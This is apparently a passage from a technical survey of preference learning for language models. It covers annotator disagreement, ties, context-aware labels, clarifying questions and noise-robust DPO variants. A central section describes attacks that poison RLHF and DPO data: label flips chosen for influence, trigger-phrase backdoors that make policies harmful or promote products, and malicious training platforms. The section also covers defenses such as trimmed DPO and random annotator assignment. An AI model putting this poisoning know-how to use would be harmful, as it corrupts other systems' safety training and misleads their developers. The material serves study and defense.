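In three control tasks, *RENEW* (2026) found small and inconsistent differences between dropping ties and labelling them 0.5. A tie option requires annotators to decide how similar two outputs must be to count as a tie, and *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on video generation, argues that this threshold is hard to standardise.

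Annotators can also report how strongly they prefer a response. In MultiPref, they mark the preferred response as slightly or significantly better. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs, which is only about 28% of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues selected. In HelpSteer2, where a gap of two points counts as a strong preference, the share of disagreements was about 63%.

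Ordinary DPO ignores stated preference strength. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that using a single β for all pairs treats every label as equally decisive. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) converts the stated strength into a margin, with equal steps between grades by default. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that standard models already learn some information about strength implicitly, because larger reward differences produce more one-sided choices. But when half of the people strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the labels still cancel, even with graded margins or a tie option.

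Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on numerical scores recovers the average reward of each response even when the data omit the annotator's context. Comparisons can't guarantee this. Regression on scores requires annotators to use the scale in the same way.

### Stating the context before the comparison

The more direct remedy for two readings is to say which one applies. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, treat a prompt as an incomplete description of what the user wants. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true margin between two responses in the user's context $c$, let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the model's estimate of it, and let $\hat c$ be the context that the model assumes. The total error is then at most

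$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term is the error in judging the responses for the right context, and the second is the effect of using the wrong one. Suppose a user wants to rescue the dough, so A's true margin is 3. A model that estimates 2.5 for this context and −2.5 for the other has a judging error of 0.5, but its total error is 5.5 if it uses the wrong context. Labels that specify the context could therefore help more than extra votes on an unclear prompt.

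The paper introduces a dataset to test whether models can use context, in which the preferred response changes with the context. For example, when the prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, the preferred essay covers nutrition and history in one context and economics in the other. Without context, all nine models tested were right about half the time. With a one-sentence criterion, the eight existing models were right 68 to 93% of the time, and a small model trained on this kind of data reached 98.5%. People agreed with the intended answers 97% of the time.

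The task was easy by design because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples so that the context would determine the answer. On ordinary Chatbot Arena votes, adding a context guessed by GPT-4 raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Some models also ignored instructions, including one Llama 3 model that, given a context that called for bad answers, still chose the normally preferred response 86.5% of the time on one dataset.

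Context also helps people agree, though the evidence is weaker. Malaviya and colleagues added follow-up questions and answers to unclear prompts, such as "Do you have hypertension?" for a question about coffee. When judges saw this context with the same responses, human agreement rose by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points across three pairs of models, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Agreement among language-model judges rose significantly, by 7.8 to 10.6 points. Judges who saw context also cited style less often.

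Context reversed people's ranking of the models in two of the three pairs, but only when the models were given it too, not just the judges. Without context, people preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, and showing the context only to the judges barely changed this. When both models could adapt their responses to the context, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%. Between two open-weight models, Jamba 1.5 led Gemma 2 by 54% to 39% without context, but Gemma 2 won by 49% to 34% when both models had it.

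During training, the policy's input has to include the context. If only the annotators see it, the pooled labels again mix opposite preferences for the same input.

### Asking a clarifying question

A deployed model often has to ask for the context. In the bread example, asking raises the value of the answer from 2 points for the compromise to 3, so it is worthwhile if the delay reduces that value by less than 1 point. For the near tie, asking which answer the user wants would add almost nothing.

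*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) adds a small component to a frozen language model and uses reinforcement learning to teach it to ask questions only when the reply would change the result. The method outperformed two other reinforcement-learning methods at choosing how many questions to ask, but the task was narrow, since the model only had to work out which object a person meant.

Preference data can teach a model to answer ambiguous prompts instead of asking for clarification if annotators judge the clarifying question without seeing the answer that would follow. A complete answer to the wrong question may then look more helpful. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a method that avoids this by simulating the rest of the conversation, scoring each question by the accuracy of the final answer, and training on the results with DPO. According to the paper, clarifying questions are still rare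 in practice.

Automatic judges may add to the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that a language-model judge scored clarifying questions 6.94 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.48 for responses that covered several readings of a prompt. Among the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test built from real conversations, they found six unclear ones where a model had asked for clarification, and the judge marked that model down in five of them.

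### Predicting a distribution of rewards

Another approach is to leave the prompt unchanged and predict a distribution of rewards, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did with the HH data. Unlike a single reward, a distribution can distinguish the table's two-readings case, where A's reward has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, from the near-tie case, where everyone values A at 1.1.

Zhang and colleagues trained models on all the annotators' labels to predict a mean and a variance for each response. They measured how well each model could tell pairs that strongly divided annotators from pairs they agreed on, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary reward models scored 0.40 to 0.49. The new models scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted preferences about as accurately as the ordinary ones. A model that predicted the full distribution of HelpSteer2's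 five grades reached 0.65. At these scores, none of the models can reliably identify individual pairs that divide annotators.

The learned variances are also hard to interpret, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the model's predicted preferences unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that two yes-or-no quality labels per response, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good, can determine the scale.

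Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 2, and the rewards follow a Gaussian distribution. If 84% of people call a response at least acceptable and 16% call it good, its mean reward is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 4. The method improved reward models and the resulting policies on four datasets with divided preferences, but its quality labels came from other reward models and language-model judges, whose disagreements may differ from people's.

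Even an accurate variance doesn't show what the competing readings are. A Gaussian also puts the most likely reward of A at 1.5, which nobody in the example gives it. A distribution over grades can have two peaks, so it can at least show the split.

### What a disagreement filter removes

Many developers drop contested pairs. HelpSteer2's original release left out pairs with high disagreement, and Chen and colleagues note that Llama 3's developers discarded pairs with similar responses. Dropping near ties has some support, since plain DPO did better without them in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

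But a filter based on votes does not distinguish between reasons for disagreement. Suppose four annotators label each pair and the developer keeps only unanimous results. This keeps about 82% of pairs with a margin of 3 and a clear prompt, but removes about 87% of both the near ties and the split readings in the table. Dropping the near ties loses little, but the split readings are the evidence that a prompt needs context or a clarifying question. About 13% of the split readings survive by chance and enter training as if everyone agreed.

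The filter can also remove correct minority labels. In the *Diverging Preferences* samples, errors in a response contributed to 14% of disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. Such errors can be hard to spot, and if only one annotator in four notices a false claim, the 3–1 vote looks like any other disagreement.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a narrower filter. It removes logically inconsistent labels but keeps cases where one annotator grades the losing response "normal" and another grades it "bad". Developers could also sort contested pairs before discarding any. They could drop pairs that most annotators call a tie, send factual disputes to an expert, and return pairs with strong preferences on both sides to annotators with each interpretation written out.

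## Deliberately corrupted preferences

The errors described so far are unintentional. An attacker who corrupts preference data can choose which labels to change, so the overall error rate is a poor guide to the damage. Randomly flipping 1% of labels barely affects a policy, but some published attacks succeeded by changing less than 1% of the data.

### What an attacker can change

Attackers differ in what they can change, how much of the data they can reach and what they want.

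A hired annotator can usually change only labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls the malicious annotator arguably the most realistic threat. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) consider attackers who create fake accounts, pay off real annotators or infect their devices with malware. Money and the number of accounts limit how many labels these attackers can flip. Wu and colleagues say that even manual screening can't reliably catch flipped labels, because an unusual preference may be sincere.

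People who contribute data can change whole pairs, for example by editing the winning response or adding text to the prompt. If the added text is a trigger phrase, this makes a backdoor attack possible.

A company that trains models for others has even more access. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a training platform that searches a customer's data for pairs on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of their labels. The customer's own copy of the data could still look normal.

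Ordinary users can also attack a model if its developer trains on their votes, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because users control the prompt as well as the vote, they can choose which topics to influence. The same risk applies to Chatbot Arena and to the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which infers preferences from Reddit votes.

Some attackers want to make the policy worse in general, while others want to promote or suppress something specific, such as a competitor's product or information about vaccines. A backdoor serves either aim and is harder to notice, because the policy behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

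### The 0.5% and 0.3% figures

In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) found that corrupting 0.5% of the data is enough to make a policy trained with DPO harmful. They used 42,537 pairs about harmlessness from Anthropic's HH dataset, reversed the labels of about 212 pairs and added a trigger to those prompts. Earlier backdoor attacks, on policies trained by reinforcement learning, had needed 3 to 4% of the data.

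GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the resulting Llama-2-7B policy's responses from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the average rating was 3.42 when the corrupted 0.5% of pairs were chosen for their influence and 2.26 when they were chosen at random. With random selection, 4% of the pairs had to be corrupted for the average to reach 3.43. After only two passes, the averages at 0.5% were 2.09 for influence-based selection and 1.99 for random selection, so the attack depended on long training.

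The attack also required a lot of access. The team could edit prompts, and it chose the pairs using a policy it had already trained on the clean dataset. The most influential pairs for Llama-2-7B had almost no overlap with those for the other two models tested, so an attacker who guessed the wrong model would probably do worse. Without a trigger, flipping 25% of labels chosen for their influence had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. Random flips at 50% leave no information in the labels, so this is still a powerful attack, but it requires corrupting 50 times as much of the data as the headline figure.

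Wu and colleagues controlled a reward model with a success rate of nearly 100% by flipping 0.3% of the preference labels, without changing any prompts. This was their most extreme result, for a reward model based on LLaMA-7B and trained on safety data. In many of their other tests, which included control tasks and product recommendations, similar success required flipping 1 to 10% of the labels.

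The attack succeeds if the reward model ranks the attacker's target responses above the alternatives, or below them if the attacker wants to suppress the target responses. The attack also significantly affected policies trained with the reward model, though a successful attack doesn't necessarily make every response harmful. Existing defenses against other kinds of data poisoning didn't stop it.

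### Differences between models

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) attacked 22 language models in the same way. They changed 3% of HH pairs by adding a trigger to the prompt and a mention of Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration to the winning response. After DPO training, they measured how much more often each model mentioned the target when the trigger was present.

The average increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were not reliably more resistant to the attack. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the increase was 8 points for the smallest and 54 for the largest, while among the Llama-2 models it fell from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion. The attack also worked with some triggers that were not in the training data.

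Ordinary tests can miss such attacks. Without the trigger, most of the attacked models mentioned the target about as often as clean ones did. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) reports that reward models stayed about as accurate on clean preference pairs after training on poisoned ones, so a developer who checks only average accuracy would not notice the attack.

### Why a chosen flip does more than a random one

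Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, use a simple kind of policy, called log-linear, to explain the advantage of choosing which labels to corrupt. A log-linear policy describes each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a fixed list of features $\psi(x,y)$ and gives it a probability proportional to $\exp(\psi(x,y)\cdot\theta)$. Training changes only the parameters $\theta$.

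Let $v = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ be the difference in features between the winner and the loser, and let $z$ be the winner's lead in implicit reward. The gradient of the DPO loss for this pair is $-\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,v$. Reversing the label changes it to $\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v$. Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, the difference is

$$g_{\text{flip}} - g = \beta v$$

The lead $z$ no longer appears, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same amount and in the same direction at every step of training, whatever the policy has learned. The shifts from several flips add up.

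Random flips shift the policy in many directions, and these shifts partly cancel. The remaining shift opposes what the policy learns from the data on average, so the policy learns everything a little more weakly. An attacker can instead choose pairs whose shifts all point the same way.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, of which 200 are used to train the policy to refuse dangerous requests. Now suppose 150 labels are flipped, an overall flip rate of 1.5%. If the flips are random, about three of the 200 labels become wrong. If an attacker flips 150 of the 200, only 25% of the labels on this topic still favor refusing. The learned margin is then −1.1, and with β at 0.1, the best policy reduces the odds of refusing over complying by a factor of about 59,000 compared with the reference policy.

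Shi and colleagues show the same difference with real reward models. In the experiment below, they flipped 5% of the labels used to train a small Llama reward model, then tested it on the safety and chat questions in RewardBench.

| How they chose the labels | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the reward gap between the responses | 77.7 | 57.5 |
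| By safety features inside the reward model | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Flipping labels at random did not change the safety score. Flipping the labels of pairs chosen for their safety features lowered it by about 20 points without lowering the chat score, so a general quality test would not have revealed the attack. Flipping only 0.5% of labels this way still reduced the safety score to 83.1.

### When K flips cannot succeed

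The same property makes it possible to prove that some attacks will fail. Suppose an attacker wants training to end at a particular policy. At that policy's parameters, the loss on the clean data has a gradient $g^\dagger$, which pulls training away from that policy. The attack works only if the shifts from the flipped labels cancel $g^\dagger$.

Let $G$ be the length of $g^\dagger$, minus whatever error the attacker is willing to tolerate. Yang and colleagues prove that no set of $K$ flips can succeed if any one of these conditions holds:

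$$K < \frac{G}{2\beta}, \qquad \sqrt{K}\,\|V\|_2 < G, \qquad B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big) < G^2$$

The first condition holds because one flip cannot shift the gradient by more than $2\beta$ when each response's feature vector has length at most one. In the second condition, $V$ is a matrix with one column for each pair's shift, and its spectral norm $\|V\|_2$ measures how strongly the shifts can reinforce each other. In the third, $B$ is the length of the largest shift, and $\mu$ is the greatest similarity in direction between any two shifts, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel.

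For example, suppose $K$ is 100 and $B$ is 1. If all the shifts are perpendicular, the flips can cancel a pull of at most 10. The limit rises to about 46 if $\mu$ is 0.2, and to 100 if $\mu$ is 1. An attacker can therefore cancel a larger pull when many pairs produce nearly the same shift.

In a bigger dataset, an attacker has to flip more labels, but not a larger share of them. If every pair appeared twice, the pull from the data would double, and so would the minimum number of flips. Attacks that add new pairs seem to follow a similar rule. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyzes such attacks, and according to Yang and colleagues' summary of its result, the number of pairs an attacker must add is proportional to the size of the original dataset.

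These certificates have limited practical use. Each one covers a single target policy, and an attacker who misses that target may still do harm. Calculating $g^\dagger$ also requires the correct labels, which a developer with suspect data doesn't have. If none of the conditions holds, an attack may or may not exist, and finding out is computationally hard in general.

### Trimmed DPO

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, the same team (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) also used the gradient shift to design a defense. It scores each pair by $s = \beta\|v\|$, the size of the shift that flipping its label would cause. Flipping a label changes the sign of $v$ but not its length, so tampering with the label does not change the score.

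Trimmed DPO removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight. Neither version tries to detect which labels are wrong. The developer has to supply $K$, which should be at least as large as the number of flips.

Let $N$ be the number of pairs, $S_K$ the sum of the $K$ highest scores, and $\delta$ the next highest score. With any $K$ flips, the gradient of trimmed DPO differs from that of DPO on clean data by at most

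$$\frac{K\delta + S_K}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

The first term accounts for the good data that trimming removes, and the second for flips among the remaining pairs. If training stays within a bounded region, the final parameters differ by at most this amount divided by the minimum curvature of the loss in that region, however long training lasts. This curvature can be very small, which makes the guarantee weak, so the team also tests a version that penalizes moving away from the reference policy's parameters.

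The bound doesn't show that trimming is better than plain DPO. By the same reasoning, $K$ flips can move the gradient of plain DPO by at most $S_K/N$, which is never larger than the bound for trimmed DPO. Trimming helps only when removing good data does much less harm than the worst case allows. According to the paper, its bounds don't rank the methods, so the case for trimming depends on experiments.

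The main experiment used 160,000 training pairs from SHP, with 30% of the labels flipped. The team calls this a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy trained on clean data and each policy trained on corrupted data, so lower is better. In the no-attack column, trimmed DPO uses the correct assumption that no labels were flipped.

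| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-scoring pairs flipped | Flips aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimmed DPO | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimmed DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.3 under attack | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trimming worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that trimming removes. Against flips aimed at a target policy, it did worse than plain DPO because it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs. Trimming with the penalty did much better, but mostly because of the penalty. WDPO, which is meant for differences between training data and later use, did slightly better still, ending 0.103 from the clean policy. It ended about 0.1 away in all four conditions, which suggests that it learns less from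 labels in general.

If the developer assumes a 30% attack that never happened, trimming moves the policy 0.018 away from the clean one, and the softer version moves it 0.007. These shifts are small compared with the damage from a 30% attack, but they matter more if real attacks are small.

Yang and colleagues also ran targeted attacks of different sizes on three datasets, using 6,000 training pairs from each. The next table reports a simpler version of the same measure, based on only two responses per prompt.

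| Dataset | Plain DPO, 5% flipped | Trimmed with penalty, 5% | Plain DPO, 30% flipped | Penalty alone, 30% | Trimmed with penalty, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

The defense clearly helped when the attacker flipped 20 or 30% of the labels, but at 5% it did more harm than the attack. Most published attacks use budgets of 5% or less. This attack was weak at small budgets, so the defense might compare better against a stronger one.

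None of these experiments fine-tuned a language model. The policies were log-linear, with features from a small, frozen text encoder. In a neural policy whose features change during training, the shift caused by a flip also changes, and the guarantees no longer apply. In a preliminary test with a tiny neural network on top of frozen features, trimming with the penalty reduced the divergence to 0.115, compared with 0.141 for the penalty alone and 0.213 for plain DPO. Trimming without the penalty again increased the divergence, to 0.297.

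### What smoothing does to an attack

Conservative DPO multiplies the gradient shift from each flip by $1-2\varepsilon$, while robust DPO divides it by the same number. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, conservative DPO shrinks the shift to 0.4 times its original size, and robust DPO enlarges it to 2.5 times. Since each method scales every pair's shift by the same factor, the combined shift keeps the direction the attacker chose.

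In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, robust DPO was the best method against random flips but the worst in the table against targeted ones. The team gave it the correct overall flip rate of 30%, but a targeted attack doesn't flip every pair with equal probability, which helps explain the difference.

The team didn't test conservative DPO, but the refusal example shows what to expect. With ε at 0.1, conservative DPO raises the target probability of refusing from 25% to 30%. The policy still learns to comply with dangerous requests, but the odds of refusing fall by a factor of about 4,800 instead of 59,000. Robust DPO with the same ε lowers the target to 19% and raises the factor to more than two million. If the developer sets ε to the true overall flip rate of 1.5%, neither loss makes much difference (the target is 26% with conservative DPO and 24% with robust DPO).

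As with a shared bias, smoothing limits the damage but also weakens correct preferences. A stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy (a higher β) has a similar effect, and Pathmanathan and colleagues found that their attacks worked less well under it.

### Limiting each annotator's influence

No training method can protect every topic from an attacker who can choose which labels to flip. If the attacker can flip 1% of all labels and a topic makes up 2% of the pairs, the attacker can flip half of the labels on that topic. As with a shared bias, no one can then tell from the labels which behavior is correct, and collecting more labels doesn't help if the attacker can still flip 1% of them.

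But a developer can make it harder for an attacker to choose which labels to flip. Many published attacks, including the one behind the 0.5% figure, assume the attacker can pick pairs from the whole dataset. If the developer assigns pairs to annotators at random, an attacker who supplies 1.5% of the labels would see only about three of the 200 refusal pairs in the earlier example. To make most labels on that topic wrong, the attacker would need to control more than half of the annotators.

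Collecting several votes per pair gives further protection. If attackers make up 5% of annotators and three randomly chosen people judge each pair, attackers have a majority on about 0.7% of pairs. They have more influence on close comparisons, where honest annotators may split and leave the attacker with the deciding vote. Collecting three votes per pair also costs three times as much as collecting one.

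Capping the number of labels from each account limits what one attacker can do, unless the attacker can open many accounts. Estimating each annotator's reliability is less useful here, because an attacker can answer honestly on most pairs and lie only on the few they want to influence.

Differential privacy adds randomness to training to guarantee that changing one label can change the probability of any outcome only by a small factor. Pathmanathan and colleagues mention it as an existing defense against label flips. If the factor for one label is 1.01, then 100 labels can change a probability by a factor of at most 2.7, but 1,000 labels can change it by a factor of up to about 21,000. The guarantee is therefore useful against a few bad labels but not against a large group, and the added randomness makes training less accurate.

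These protections are hardest to apply to feedback from ordinary users, who write their own prompts, so the developer can't assign topics at random. Each comparison also usually gets only one vote. A developer could treat user votes as provisional and have independent annotators check a random sample before training, with more checks on topics where a few votes could change the policy's behavior.

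## Tests of noise-robust methods on structured noise

In most tests of noise-robust training, researchers reverse a fixed share of the labels in a preference dataset at random, train on the result, and evaluate the policy on clean data. In a few studies, they instead choose which labels to reverse based on their content, and some methods behave very differently under this kind of noise.

### Random flips in a clean dataset

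*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), called wDPO in an earlier version, is a recent example of the usual test. It changes DPO in two ways. Within each batch, it lowers losses above the 70th percentile part of the way toward that value. After the first 30% of training, it also blends in the loss for the reversed label on pairs where the policy strongly prefers the labelled loser.

Its strongest rival was Dr. DPO. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) distinguish low-quality pairs from pairs with the wrong winner. They argue that ordinary DPO already tolerates low-quality pairs to a degree that depends on β, and they designed Dr. DPO to tolerate wrong winners as well. It weights each pair in proportion to $\exp(-\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}/\beta')$, so pairs that contradict the policy count for less. A smaller β′ strengthens this effect.

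Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open-weight model, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons. The table gives each policy's win rate, as judged by a language model, and the share of its responses that a safety classifier labeled unsafe.

| Method | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 30% flipped | Unsafe, no flips | Unsafe, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.2% | – | 73% | – |
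| DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 57% | 69% |
| Conservative DPO | 45.3% | 42.7% | 60% | 71% |
| Robust DPO | 46.5% | 43.0% | 58% | 66% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 52.9% | 17% | 32% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 55.1% | 13% | 22% |

CompassDPO outperformed plain DPO by 15.7 points without added label flips and by 13.3 points with them, so most of its advantage doesn't depend on the added flips. After the flips, CompassDPO and Dr. DPO each kept about three quarters of their gain over the untrained model, while plain DPO kept only 40% of a much smaller gain.

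The lead on unflipped data could come from errors already in the dataset or from training that pushes the policy harder toward the labels. Results for Llama-3-8B without added flips fit the second explanation. Robust DPO, which pushes harder than plain DPO, won 82% of comparisons, plain DPO won 69%, and conservative DPO, which pushes less hard than plain DPO, won 59%.

Rankings also change from one random-flip test to another. Dr. DPO beat robust DPO by about 10 points in the table above. But when Zhu and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, the two methods scored nearly the same using Llama-2-7B, at 61.6% and 62.1%.

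Tests with random flips also can't show what happens when most labels on a pair are wrong. CompassDPO and Dr. DPO both treat disagreement with the policy as a sign of error, so they have the same weakness as ROPO's filter once the policy has learned a shared bias. In the bread example with the length bonus, Dr. DPO with β′ at 1 would give the better response A no chance of winning, as SymPO does. CompassDPO would blend reversed labels into some correctly labelled pairs.

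### Feature-dependent noise in control tasks

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested a much wider range of errors on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), Walker (an upright two-legged walker) and Quadruped (a four-legged walker). They trained a reward model on comparisons between short stretches of movement, then used it to train the robot with reinforcement learning. A perfect run earns a return of 1,000.

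A program labelled each pair by its true return, then reversed between 10 and 40% of the labels. Li and colleagues varied which labels it reversed:

- **Uniform:** every pair has the same chance of an error.
- **Similar pairs:** errors are more likely when the two movements look alike. The researchers measured similarity either directly or after a neural network had compressed the movements.
- **Torque:** errors depend on how much the two movements differ in the force at the joints, on the theory that violent movement is hard to judge.
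- **Close pairs:** errors fall on the pairs to which the current reward model gives the most similar returns.
- **Hybrids:** errors fall on pairs that are close and also similar, or close and also different in torque.
- **Adversarial:** errors fall where the wrong label best fits the reward model's current prediction, so that a filter is least likely to catch it.

The main method in the test was RIME, which Jie Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2024. RIME filters labels rather than smoothing them. It keeps labels that roughly agree with the reward model's prediction and reverses some that strongly disagree. It measures disagreement by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a definite label equals the ordinary loss on the pair, so its filter resembles ROPO's.

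The three comparison methods have no mechanism for handling noise. PEBBLE updates the rewards of stored experience as the reward model improves, RUNE explores where the reward is uncertain, and SURF uses its own reward model to label extra pairs. The table shows average returns on HalfCheetah with 40% of labels wrong.

| Where the errors fall | RIME | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 309 | 234 | 296 | 71 |
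| Similar pairs | 270 | 231 | 206 | 93 |
| Torque | 114 | 135 | 123 | 136 |
| Close pairs | 2 | 188 | 211 | 171 |
| Close and similar pairs | 0.04 | 280 | 240 | 73 |

With uniform errors, RIME performed best of the four methods. With the same number of errors on close pairs, the robot trained with RIME learned almost nothing, and it did even worse when the pairs were also similar. The other methods did not collapse, which suggests that RIME's filter caused the failure.

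### Why the filter failed

RIME can catch a wrong label only if the reward model already predicts a large margin between the two responses. If the predicted margin is 3, a correct label has a loss of 0.05 and a wrong one has a loss of 3.05. At a margin of 0.1, the losses are 0.64 and 0.74, which are too close for the filter to separate reliably.

Errors on close pairs are also more damaging than they sound, because the reward model's estimates determine which pairs count as close. Early in training, the model may give nearly equal returns to movements that are actually very different. The model most needs correct labels for those pairs, but under this noise every label in the selected group is wrong. The affected pairs also change as the reward model changes. These errors are more like those an attacker who can see the model would introduce than those a person would make when judging near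 ties.

Once the reward model has learned some of these errors, its filter may start to reject correct labels. That would explain why RIME did worse than methods that accept every label, though Li and colleagues did not report which labels the filter kept.

HalfCheetah was the extreme case. On Walker at 40% noise, RIME's return was 113 with errors on close pairs, about the same as the 120 with uniform errors. Adversarial errors did less harm to RIME on Walker than uniform errors at all four noise rates, although they should have been the hardest to filter. On HalfCheetah at 40% noise, however, adversarial errors reduced RIME's return to 26.

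### Errors that do little harm

On Walker, structured errors were sometimes less harmful than uniform ones. With 40% of labels wrong, RIME reached a return of 360 when the errors fell on pairs of similar movements and 120 when they were uniform. Li and colleagues suggest that similar movements earn similar rewards, so ranking them in the wrong order does little harm.

This benefit wasn't consistent. At a 10% noise rate, errors on similar pairs hurt RIME slightly more than uniform errors did (an average return of 777 against 848). At 40%, RUNE benefited as RIME did, but PEBBLE did not. Each result averages only five runs, and returns often varied by more than 100 points between runs, so small differences mean little. The collapse on HalfCheetah is probably too large to be due to chance.

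Across all three robots, structured errors gave RIME a lower return than uniform errors in 83% of comparisons at a 10% noise rate, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. Results were similar on three robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, another set of simulations. The torque errors there, which the researchers based on the arm's movement instead of torque, were often easier. On a button-pressing task with 40% noise, they gave a return of 2,907, compared with 1,238 for uniform errors and 68 for errors on close pairs.

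A test with an AI annotator shows that an overall error rate can be misleading. Li and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, which of two images showed a pole closer to upright. Its answers were wrong 45.8% of the time, but a policy trained on them still learned to balance the pole in CartPole. Returns near zero are best in this task, and the policy's return was −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random.

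Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images. If 90% of pairs were too similar to judge and the model guessed on all of them, 45% of its labels would be wrong even if it got every other pair right. If 45% of labels were flipped at random, about 45% of the labels on the clear pairs would be wrong too.

Larger versions of the model made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes did more harm than random ones. The 32-billion-parameter version was wrong 7% of the time and led to a return of −158, compared with −22 for random errors at the same rate, though this comparison rests on a single run. On a harder task, in which a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, neither labels from any version of the model nor labels with matching random errors produced a successful policy.

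### How often filtering lost

Li and colleagues report that RIME was not consistently the best of the four methods in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. RIME does better in their tables of average final returns, which cover eight kinds of noise at four rates, or 32 cases per robot. There, it failed to come first in 26 cases on HalfCheetah (81%), 16 on Walker (50%) and 9 on Quadruped (28%). Li and colleagues may have based their percentages on whole learning curves instead of final returns.

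If all four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time. Filtering therefore helped on Walker and Quadruped overall, even though most of the noise was structured. The study provides stronger evidence that a filter can fail badly under particular errors than that filters are useless against structured noise.

Knowing the type of error helps a great deal. Li and colleagues knew that errors fell on similar pairs. When they also knew what share of labels was wrong, they dropped or down-weighted that share of pairs, starting with the most similar, before applying RIME. On Walker, this consistently beat RIME alone. When they didn't know the share, they kept only the least similar half of the pairs, which still helped at noise rates of 30% and 40%.

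### Close pairs in language data

Zhu and colleagues made a related comparison with language models, using Anthropic's HH data with 40% label noise. They either flipped labels at random or made flips more likely when the true reward margin was small. Unlike the errors on close pairs in the control tasks, these flips depended on the true margin, and no pair had a flip rate above one half.

| Method | Win rate, random flips | Win rate, more flips on close pairs |
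|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.4% | 53.5% |
| SamS, a filtering method | 60.1% | 57.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 61.8% | 58.5% |
| PORT | 65.9% | 62.5% |

Plain DPO did equally well under both kinds of noise, but each robust method lost about 3 points when the errors depended on the margin. Dr. DPO's lead over DPO fell from 8.4 points to 5.0. The paper also reports safety scores, but these rise and fall almost exactly with the win rates, so they add little independent evidence.

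PORT, Zhu and colleagues' own method, compares the responses token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). It gives less weight to positions where the policy assigns a much higher probability to the labelled loser's token than to the winner's. With the paper's settings, however, every weight lies between about 1.1 and 2.0, while ordinary DPO uses a weight of 1. PORT therefore scales up the implicit reward at every position. This is much like raising β, which also keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, and it may explain some of PORT's advantage.

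The paper's theory helps explain when giving less weight to suspicious labels works. If labels are flipped at random, a sufficient condition for it to work is that the flip rate ε exceeds the average chance that the policy gives the wrong response. This chance is 50% at the start of training, so the condition fails for any flip rate below one half. It can hold later, when the policy separates most pairs correctly and has started to memorise wrong labels. CompassDPO waits before it blends in reversed labels, which fits this account.

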